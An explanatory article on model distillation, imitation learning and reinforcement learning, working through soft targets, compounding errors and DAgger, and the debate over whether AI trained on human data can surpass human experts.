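# Learning from a Teacher: Model Distillation, Human Demonstrations and AI Progress Beyond Human Level

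## How a model learns from a teacher, and what "beyond human level" means

Model distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. People are teachers in roughly the same sense, because a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its abilities from training on text that people wrote. This comparison suggests a limit on AI progress, since a student who only copies a teacher ends up, at best, about as good as the teacher. How far this limit applies to AI models depends on what they are trained to do and on what counts as surpassing the teacher.

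A model here is a neural network, a very large formula whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes examples in batches. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the target.

People use the word "teaching" for three different ways of training a model. In distillation, the student model learns to match another model's output. In imitation learning, it learns to match what a person did in the same situation, such as the word a writer put next, the turn a driver made or the move a chess player chose. Both methods need an answer to copy, and the loss falls as the student's output gets closer to that answer. The third method is training with a grader, which scores the student's attempts without giving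 it an answer to copy. The grader can be anything that does this, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, the rules of a game or a human judge.

Companies train chatbots through both copying and grading. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, counts training on sample answers by paid workers as imitation, because the model learns to predict what those workers would write. When the same workers rate the model's own answers, the model learns to produce answers that people judge to be good, and people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have produced. Cunningham also counts self-play, which led to superhuman programs in backgammon, chess and Go, as a form of grading, because the program gets direct feedback on whether it has won.

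### Soft targets and the distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators had compressed a group of models into one. They worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

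qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

In this example, a teacher with three classes assigns them the (invented) logits 8, 4 and 0 for a photograph of a BMW. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 and taking exponentials gives e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. These sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the last column.

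| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

A human label for this photograph would be a hard target, with 100% on "BMW" and nothing on the other classes. The teacher's full set of probabilities is a soft target, which contains more information. It gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot", and Hinton and colleagues argue that such ratios among the wrong answers contain much of what a network has learned about how to generalize. In their example from handwritten digits, one version of a 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way around. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at temperature 1 the probabilities are so small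 that they barely affect the loss. Raising the temperature makes the differences large enough to train on.

The loss itself is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities pᵢ and the student's probabilities qᵢ, with both models at the same raised temperature:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Soft targets can expose errors that a hard label misses. Suppose one student has exactly the teacher's logits for the BMW, while another has the last two swapped, so it gives "carrot" a higher probability than the teacher does. Against the hard label at temperature 1, both have a loss of about 0.02 because both give the right class a probability of 98.2%. Against the soft targets at temperature 4, the first student's loss is 0.83 and the second's is 0.99, so training can correct the swap.

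The faithful student's 0.83 is also the lowest possible loss. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the cross-entropy as a sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and which the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, and a student trained on this loss alone reaches the minimum only by copying the teacher's probabilities exactly, including its mistakes.

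In practice, the student often trains on the correct labels too, where they are available. Hinton and colleagues take a weighted average of the loss on the soft targets and an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label, which they compute at temperature 1 and usually give a considerably lower weight. They multiply the soft-target loss by T² because its effect on the parameters shrinks as 1/T², and changing the temperature would otherwise change the balance between the two losses. The true labels add information that does not come from the teacher. A small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found that erring toward the correct answer helps.

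The temperature, T, determines how much of the teacher the student has to copy. When T is very high, training amounts to matching each of the teacher's logits, including the strongly negative ones, which may be mostly noise. Students with 300 or more units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better, probably because a network that small does best when it ignores part of what the teacher encodes.

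### The student that never had a 3

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher, a network with two layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units, trained on the labels alone, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74.

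The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it got about 87% of the threes right without training on any. Most of its errors on threes occurred because its bias for 3, a constant added to that class's logit, was much too low. When the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, total errors fell to 109, and the student got 98.6% of the threes right, missing only 14. In a harsher version of the experiment, the student trained only on images of 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test set wrong, but only 13.2% after a similar correction to two biases, even though it had no training examples of the other eight digits.

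The size of the correction was chosen for the best result on the test images, so the 98.6% is slightly too high. A later reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoided this by setting the bias so that the student's average probability for 3 matched the share of 3s in the training data. In its single run, the student went from 91.9% of 3s correct to 97.8%, about the same as the teacher's 97.4%. The reproduction also explains how the student learns which shapes suggest a 3. Some 5s and 8s look a little like a 3, and the teacher gives the class 3 a small probability for those images. Because these probabilities are small, the student also underestimates the probability of a 3 on all images, and adding a single constant corrects this.

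A student can thus generalize well beyond the examples in its training set. This student did not surpass its teacher in any way that matters here, because the teacher had trained on thousands of 3s and the student learned about them only through the teacher's probabilities.

### People as the teacher

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is a stretch of text, and its classes are tokens, which are words and pieces of words. There may be 100,000 of them, and the model gives each one a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, the loss at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. This is the cross-entropy from the previous pages with a hard target, which puts all the weight on one class.

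Averaged over many texts, the hard targets are equivalent to soft ones. Suppose a phrase in the training data is followed by "blue" 60% of the time, "red" 30% and "green" 10%. The average loss on that phrase is −(0.6 log q(blue) + 0.3 log q(red) + 0.1 log q(green)), which is the distillation loss with these shares in place of the teacher's probabilities. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. Pretraining therefore copies a mixture of everyone who wrote something similar, and the mixture need not resemble any one of them.

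The formula is the same whether people or a model wrote the text. Many companies distill from a teacher's written answers without using its probabilities, which Song and Zheng call sequence-level distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Kevin Lu points out that answers sampled from a teacher give an unbiased estimate of its probabilities. Training on them therefore has the same objective as training on soft targets, but each token provides less information.

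Researchers who study robots and self-driving cars know the same procedure as behavior cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning: record what an expert did in each situation and make those actions as probable as possible. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a text of H tokens a₁, …, a_H that follows a prompt x, training picks the model π that maximizes

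Σₕ log π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁)

summed over all texts in the data. Foster, Block and Misra state the same equivalence in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (2024). If the model is flexible enough to represent the source of the text exactly, then with more data the quality of its output, on any bounded measure, approaches the quality of the source's output. This is about as close as the theory comes to the proverb about pupils and masters.

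Errors can accumulate when the student model is not flexible enough. The student trains on situations that its teacher reached, but in use it continues from its own earlier output. A small mistake therefore leads to a situation that its training covered poorly, where another mistake is more likely. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a car that slowly drifts off the road. According to Song and Zheng, the accumulated error in the worst case grows with the square of the task's length.

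### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself. The student writes an answer, and for each token the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text. Training then lowers the reverse KL divergence, which is the average over the student's own text of log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token). If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher 1%, the penalty at that token is log 50, or about 3.9; if they agree, it is zero. The reverse form penalizes the student for writing what the teacher finds unlikely, whereas ordinary distillation penalizes it for neglecting anything the teacher might have written. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account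 for melting. The large teacher's heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier text. An attempt of N tokens yields N separate corrections, so the information grows in proportion to its length. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signal is poor when the two models are very different, because the teacher then gives near-zero probability to much of what the student writes and the penalties become huge and erratic. The method has nonetheless spread quickly, and Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the language models whose developers use it or something close to it. The student is still trained to match the teacher, and the penalty reaches zero when the two behave identically.

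In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. Lu compares it to playing chess without a coach, where a player learns only at the end of each game whether it was a win. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of one's own moves. However long the attempt, a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the outcome of a fair coin toss, and usually less. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares how much a model can learn from a shown answer and from a score. If the model has a chance p of being right, a shown answer gives −log₂ p bits, and a score gives at most −p log₂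 p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Both give one bit when p is one half. An untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" by picking one of 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from being shown "blue", but only about 0.0002 bits, on average, from being told whether its guess was right.

The gap is even wider for long tasks. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining gives a model up to 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 for most of training. He estimates that reinforcement learning gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on reasoning problems, and perhaps one per million on the longest software tasks. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases a reply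 on the second point.

Most of the bits in pretraining concern details irrelevant to the task, such as a writer's exact choice of words, while every bit from a grader concerns success at the task. That would explain why reinforcement learning can improve a language model sharply in as few as ten training steps. The essay acknowledges that because the grader provides so few bits, the method works only on a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

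### Four strengths of "beyond human level"

Cunningham separates four meanings of the claim that a model is better than people, each with its own bar. Let a be the true answer to a question and hᵢ the answer of person i. Error is the squared distance from the truth, averaged over questions (written E below). A model passes a bar if its error is no greater than the error given for that bar in the second column.

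| Bar | Error to match or beat | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person ("weak") | average over people of E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 8 | 13 |
| People's averaged answer ("medium") | E[(a − average of hᵢ)²] | 4 | 9 |
| Best person ("strong") | lowest E[(a − hᵢ)²] of any one person | 8 | 1 |
| Best person on each question ("super-strong") | E[lowest (a − hᵢ)² on that question] | 0 | 1 |

The two cases are invented, each with two people and two questions. In case A, one person is exactly right on the first question and 4 too high on the second, and the other person is the reverse. Each has an average squared error of 8. Their averaged answer is 2 too high on both questions, so its average squared error is 4, which is better than either person's. In case B, one person is 1 too high on both questions and the other is 5 too high on both, so their averaged answer is 3 too high and does worse than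 the first person. This is why Cunningham says that the second and third bars have no fixed order. The last bar is always at least as hard as beating the best person, since it lets a different expert answer each question. The averaged answer can be harder to beat than the last bar if people err on opposite sides of the truth and their errors cancel.

A chatbot that answers medical questions better than a randomly chosen adult has passed only the weak bar. To pass the super-strong bar, it would have to answer each question at least as well as the leading specialist on that question. Cunningham, who derives five ways a model that copies people might outdo them, thinks imitation can easily reach the first three bars and treats the fourth as the interesting one.

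The fourth bar has little meaning for some tasks. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than individual readers but can hardly be right where all of them are wrong. Whether a dog was in a photographed scene, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people think. But most tests of image recognition treat human labels as the truth, so a model that correctly found a dog every labeler had missed would lose a point. Cunningham concludes that many of the usual tests could not show when a model had surpassed people.

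### The forecast and three answers to it

If AI learns from people as a student learns from a teacher, we might expect it to climb quickly toward human ability and level off near it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning for this forecast before disputing it: a model that only learns to imitate the probabilities in human data should not be expected to outperform the humans at what they were trying to do. Ord makes a milder forecast, that progress slows near the top of the human range because there are no better techniques left to copy, much as a country's growth slows once it has caught up with richer ones.

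Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a model cannot surpass people by imitation alone. They think imitation yields competence, and they expect superhuman ability to come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Zhang and colleagues reject this limit, as do Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, because a model trained on many people can outperform every one of them. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) describes imitation as continuous with and complementary to reinforcement learning, so that a model's own practice starts from the teacher's level.

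## The view that a copying learner stops at its teacher's level

Silver and Sutton claim that imitation alone cannot surpass people. Zhang and colleagues oppose this claim, but they prove a precise mathematical version of it for an idealized student before looking for ways around it.

### Why a perfect copy earns its teachers' average

Suppose that k teachers answer questions, and that each question in the training data goes to one of them at random. On a question x, teacher i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each answer then appears in the training data in proportion to the teachers' average probability for it:

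f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

As with a single teacher, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student matches these shares, so the best possible student answers with exactly the probabilities f̄.

Now let r(x, y) be the score that answer y earns on question x. A model's average score on x is the sum of each answer's score times its probability. Averaging the teachers' probabilities therefore averages their scores too:

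Σ_y f̄(y|x) r(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) r(x, y) ]

The left side is the student's average score, and the right side is the mean of the teachers' average scores. With one teacher, the student does as well as the teacher. With several, it matches the best teacher only if all are equally good.

In this invented example, three chess players face the same position, which offers one winning move, one drawing move and one losing move.

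| | Winning move (1 point) | Drawing move (½ point) | Losing move (0 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Player B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Player C | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Perfect copy of all three | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.55 |

The copy scores 0.55, the mean of the three players' scores, and does worse than both A and B. Its score exactly matches the lowest bar on Cunningham's scale, the level of the average person.

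The proof depends on four assumptions, and the rival views deny one or more of them.

- The student has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities, so it copies the teachers' careless slips as faithfully as their skill.
- The student gives each answer as often as the teachers did. In the chess example, a student that always played its most probable move would win every time.
- Every teacher is equally likely to answer any given question. Abreu and colleagues replace the equal weights 1/k with g(i|x), the probability that question x reaches teacher i. If doctors answer most of the medical questions and lawyers most of the legal ones, the student copies doctors on medicine and lawyers on law, and it can outscore each of them overall.
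- The training data cover every question that the student will face. If nobody answered a question, the loss does not depend on what the student would answer, and the proof has no bearing on its score.

Part of the ceiling remains even without the third assumption. The weights can then be unequal, but the student's score on any single question is still a weighted average of the teachers' scores on it. A perfect copy can therefore match the best person on each question, which is Cunningham's highest bar, but cannot do better.

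### Errors that grow with the length of the task

No real student is a perfect copy, and on long tasks small imperfections can add up quickly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse than its teacher a student can do when its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations. Suppose the student errs at a rate of e per step in the situations its teacher reached. In the worst case, it gets every step after its first error wrong, so in a task of T steps, an error at step t can lead to about T − t more. Adding up e × (T − t) over all steps gives roughly eT²/2. Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound of eT².

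Errors can grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a case in which each answer depends on the previous one. One such task is tracking whether a lamp is on while someone flips the switch. During training, the student always sees the correct previous state. In use, it relies on its own last answer, so one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip makes them right again. The table gives the expected number of mistakes for a student with an error rate of one in a thousand.

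| Steps (T) | If each error spoiled only one step (eT) | Lamp task | Worst-case bound (eT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 steps, a student that was right 99.9% of the time in training gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The student first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the student reached with the action the expert would have taken. The student retrains on the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. On-policy distillation applies the same principle to language models.

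The researchers tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human player supplied the correct steering, and the student steered from small images of the screen. A student that only copied the player's laps did not improve when given more laps, because they were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. A student trained with DAgger no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copying student often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it never showed how to get free.

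DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm a single error can do. If the student errs at rate e in the situations it reaches by its own actions, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most ueT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward. With u = 3, an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for plain copying. But if one error can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The student also still learns from the expert's actions, and the guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so DAgger removes one reason for a student to fall short of its teacher but gives it no way to surpass the teacher.

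Later theory weakened the compounding-error argument, especially for language models. The squared bound applies to a student trained to disagree with the expert on as few steps as possible. Language models train on a logarithmic loss instead, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* finds that the squared term disappears for this loss under three conditions: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the student can represent the expert exactly, and the student uses the same parameters at every step. The proof covers whole attempts. The student and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting. A student that rarely departs from the expert's recorded attempts will therefore rarely depart from what the expert would do when acting on its own. Its shortfall grows at most in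 proportion to the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did not fall further behind as the tasks got longer. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

However, people do not always give the same answer to the same question. With such teachers, if each step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations a student needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, no imitation method avoids this, even one that lets the student ask the expert for corrections.

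The problem also returns when the student is too small to represent its teacher, as is common when a company distills a large model into a small one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training method that adds up losses token by token can then produce a student worse than the best one available by a factor proportional to the length of the text. The problem can be even worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as the angle of a joint. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system, although demonstrations that cover enough situations prevent this.

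Compounding errors therefore support the view less strongly than the averaging proof does. They explain why a poor copy performs worse than its teacher, and a larger student or more varied demonstrations can reduce them.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In their 2025 essay, they argue that most of the human data that could still improve a strong model has either gone into training already or soon will. More of the same data would still not be enough, because it doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved or technologies that nobody has invented. They also don't expect a fixed method of generating artificial data to help for long, since a model soon outgrows it. They want data that improves as the model does, and they think only the model's own experience can provide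 it.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error with the proof checker. It became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. This is good evidence for the value of a grader, but it is poor evidence against starting from imitation because AlphaProof began with human proofs.

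Silver and Sutton's ceiling also applies to learning from some human graders. If an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has tried it, the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Cunningham observes that people can recognize answers they could not have produced, which suggests that this ceiling is higher than the one on pure copying, but human judgment still sets it. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or the strength of a new material. People can still supply these rewards by reporting what happened. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

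In their essay, Silver and Sutton also imagine training a model on the reasoning of earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits 5,000 years ago, gods 1,000 years ago and Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People moved past each of these ways of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that a model with no way to do the same becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

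This argument is strongest for facts that only an experiment can reveal. It is weaker for theorems. Their proofs follow from axioms and definitions already in the training data, so a model may be able to derive a result it has never seen. The averaging proof does not settle the matter, since it covers only questions the teachers answered.

### Goals and the "bitter lesson"

Sutton made a similar distinction in September 2025, when Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*). Patel pointed out that language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving math problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works, which requires experience of the consequences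 of actions.

Sutton objected that imitation has no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward. A language model in pretraining learns what a person said in a certain situation, but nothing in that training defines the right thing to say. Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal. Sutton replied that it does not count, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. He concluded that imitation does not even provide prior knowledge for later learning, because a prior is a first guess at the truth and there has to be some truth to check it against.

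The loss does define a right answer in a narrow sense, which is the token the writer used. But it rewards copying a blunder as much as copying an insight, so the perfect copy in the chess example plays the losing move 30% of the time. Sutton's point therefore supports a ceiling on pure imitation. His further conclusion about prior knowledge does not follow, because a grader can later supply the missing standard for what makes an answer good, and a model that has copied people may already give some answers that the grader scores highly.

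Sutton also argued from history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes how AI methods that relied on human knowledge repeatedly lost to methods that could use more computation. A common example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and surpassed the versions that were first trained on human games. Sutton told Patel that language models are a mixed case because they use huge amounts of computation but also take in much human knowledge, and their growth is limited by the data available on the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

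Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for such a system. Sutton answered that it could in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers become locked into the approach they know. The record of past projects does not show that the next one must fail in the same way. Sutton also cited animals and young children, who in his view do not learn by imitation.

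Silver and Sutton expect superhuman agents rather than a plateau near human ability, and they think today's technology is already a strong enough foundation for such agents, given the right algorithms. They say that copying people "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important tasks and "likely cannot". That claim would support a forecast of a plateau only if developers relied on imitation alone, but companies already train their chatbots with graders as well.

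### Ineffable Intelligence

Both researchers have since founded companies to pursue this approach. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton started with a former student to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that a model has to keep updating its picture of the world. Sutton now estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

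In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. EQT, an investor, describes the project on its *Current Portfolio* page as a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, another investor, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining and no imitation. This plan is more radical than AlphaProof's, which started from human proofs. If it works, it will show that an AI system can learn without human teachers, but it will not test how far a system can get by copying them.

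In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment (a startup's first major funding) to date, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to provide its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September it confirmed that it had hired six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. The company declined to comment further, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any results.

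## The view that a model trained on many people can outdo each of them

The averaging proof treats teachers as people who answer questions. But a writer often knows things that a reader could not work out from the text so far, such as a choice made in advance or a measurement just taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2023 that predicting such text can take more ability than writing it.

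### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. A person can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. Factoring is easy when the primes are small. When they have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage this with large primes. The example shows only that predicting text may take more ability than writing it.

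Much ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper may report something that surprised the experimenters, and a news story may describe an event that nobody foresaw. An essay can take days to write, while the model has only a fixed number of processing steps to predict each token. Yudkowsky also distinguished predicting human errors from making them. An actor can work out which mistakes a character would make without being prone to them.

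The averaging proof still holds in these cases. After 8,633, the list always continues with 89 and 97, so a perfect copy gives those numbers a probability of 100%. But the copy's teacher is the written record, which can be more accurate than any person answering the same question without help.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to astronomy. In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with his theory of gravitation. Brahe never found either law. In the example, an AI trains only on texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Brahe could look up and see where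 Mars was, but the AI would have to calculate the planet's position and the dates on which it appears to reverse direction. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that helped it work out how planets move.

The page concludes that predicting people is enough to surpass them "in principle". It separates this from the question of whether today's models, training methods and data are good enough, and says current language models are not quite there yet.

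### What a task rewards and what training produces

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level, but objected that the reward for a task is a poor guide to what a system will learn. People have a strong incentive to predict lottery numbers, for example, but nobody has learned to do it. A model has limited computing power, and training directs that power to wherever it reduces the loss most efficiently. Predicting a writer's random slips would take a great deal of computing power and barely reduce the loss. For systematic errors, the method that needs the least computation may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind them, which would make the model more like the writer.

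The critic also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's task is harder than being a person. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that can affect that input. Both tasks are unlimited, so we can't infer from the task how able a learner will become, which depends on how the learner works and on its limits.

By this standard, Brahe's journal supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the list of primes does, because the motion of Mars follows a fairly simple pattern, and learning that pattern would improve the prediction of every entry in the journal.

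Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions as they orbit. The model's predictions were very accurate. If it had recovered Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations to new tasks would have depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, but they showed little sign of this. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the model had produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

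This result is consistent with both sides of the argument. Predicting Brahe's journal requires only accurate forecasts, and the model could make them for its simulated planets. But it did not learn the general law that would have let it solve other problems, because its training did not require it to.

The model's design was part of the reason. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the transformer received each position as a separate token, so at the start of training it treated two neighboring points in space as unrelated. It could have learned a good map of space from the data, but did not fully do so. Transformers built on simple assumptions, including that nearby positions are similar, learned much better. Such a model learned something like Kepler's geometry of whole orbits when given a long history of positions, and something like Newton's forces when given only the most recent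 ones. The assumptions were general and contained little information about gravity, but the researchers knew which law they wanted the model to find, an advantage that a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham describes five ways an imitator could surpass people. They differ in what they require and in how well they would let the imitator perform, on a scale from the average person to the best person on each question.

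| Mechanism | Where the advantage comes from | Highest bar it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People's random errors cancel out | Best person |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know | Best person |
| Interpolation | The model combines observations that different people made | Best person on each question |
| Priors | The model's starting assumptions fit the world better than people's do | Best person on each question |
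| Tacit knowledge | The model can make use of judgments that people cannot explain | Best person on each question |

Noise is the simplest of these. People give different answers to the same question, and one person may answer differently from day to day. A model that always gives the typical answer avoids this variation.

Specialization explains why a chatbot can answer questions about fish like a fish biologist and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian. It also works in narrower fields. If pediatric radiologists label children's scans and veterinary radiologists label animals' scans, a model trained on all the labels could outperform any one radiologist overall. Specialization fails to help when the people who write most about a topic know least about it, as with conspiracy theories.

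Interpolation can produce an answer that nobody knew. In this invented example, adapted from Cunningham's model, two gardeners write down what they have seen. Anna's plot yields 8 kg of tomatoes with water and fertilizer, and her plot with fertilizer but no extra water yields 4 kg. Ben also gets 8 kg with both, and 6 kg with water but no fertilizer. Anna knows that water adds 4 kg, and Ben knows that fertilizer adds 2 kg. A model trained on both records can predict that a plot with neither will yield 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 kg, which neither gardener could know alone. The prediction depends on the two effects simply adding together and on the gardeners writing only about what they have seen. If both had guessed at the yield of every kind of plot, Cunningham expects that the model would have learned roughly the average of their beliefs and done worse than Anna on Anna's plots.

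As a real example, Cunningham cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which handled Catalan fairly well even though only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. But as of 2023, Cunningham had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer reliably and no person could.

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing any data, and two learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same observations. The Brahe example works this way. Cunningham adds that the wording of the question would matter. A model asked where Venus will be on June 16 should give the answer that astronomers of the time would have given, but a model asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" should predict what they would have seen. A model might therefore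 make better predictions than its teachers and still repeat their theory when asked about it. Simple statistical formulas have outperformed experts since the 1950s at clinical judgments based on a few measurements, but Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model outperformed experts because of better priors.

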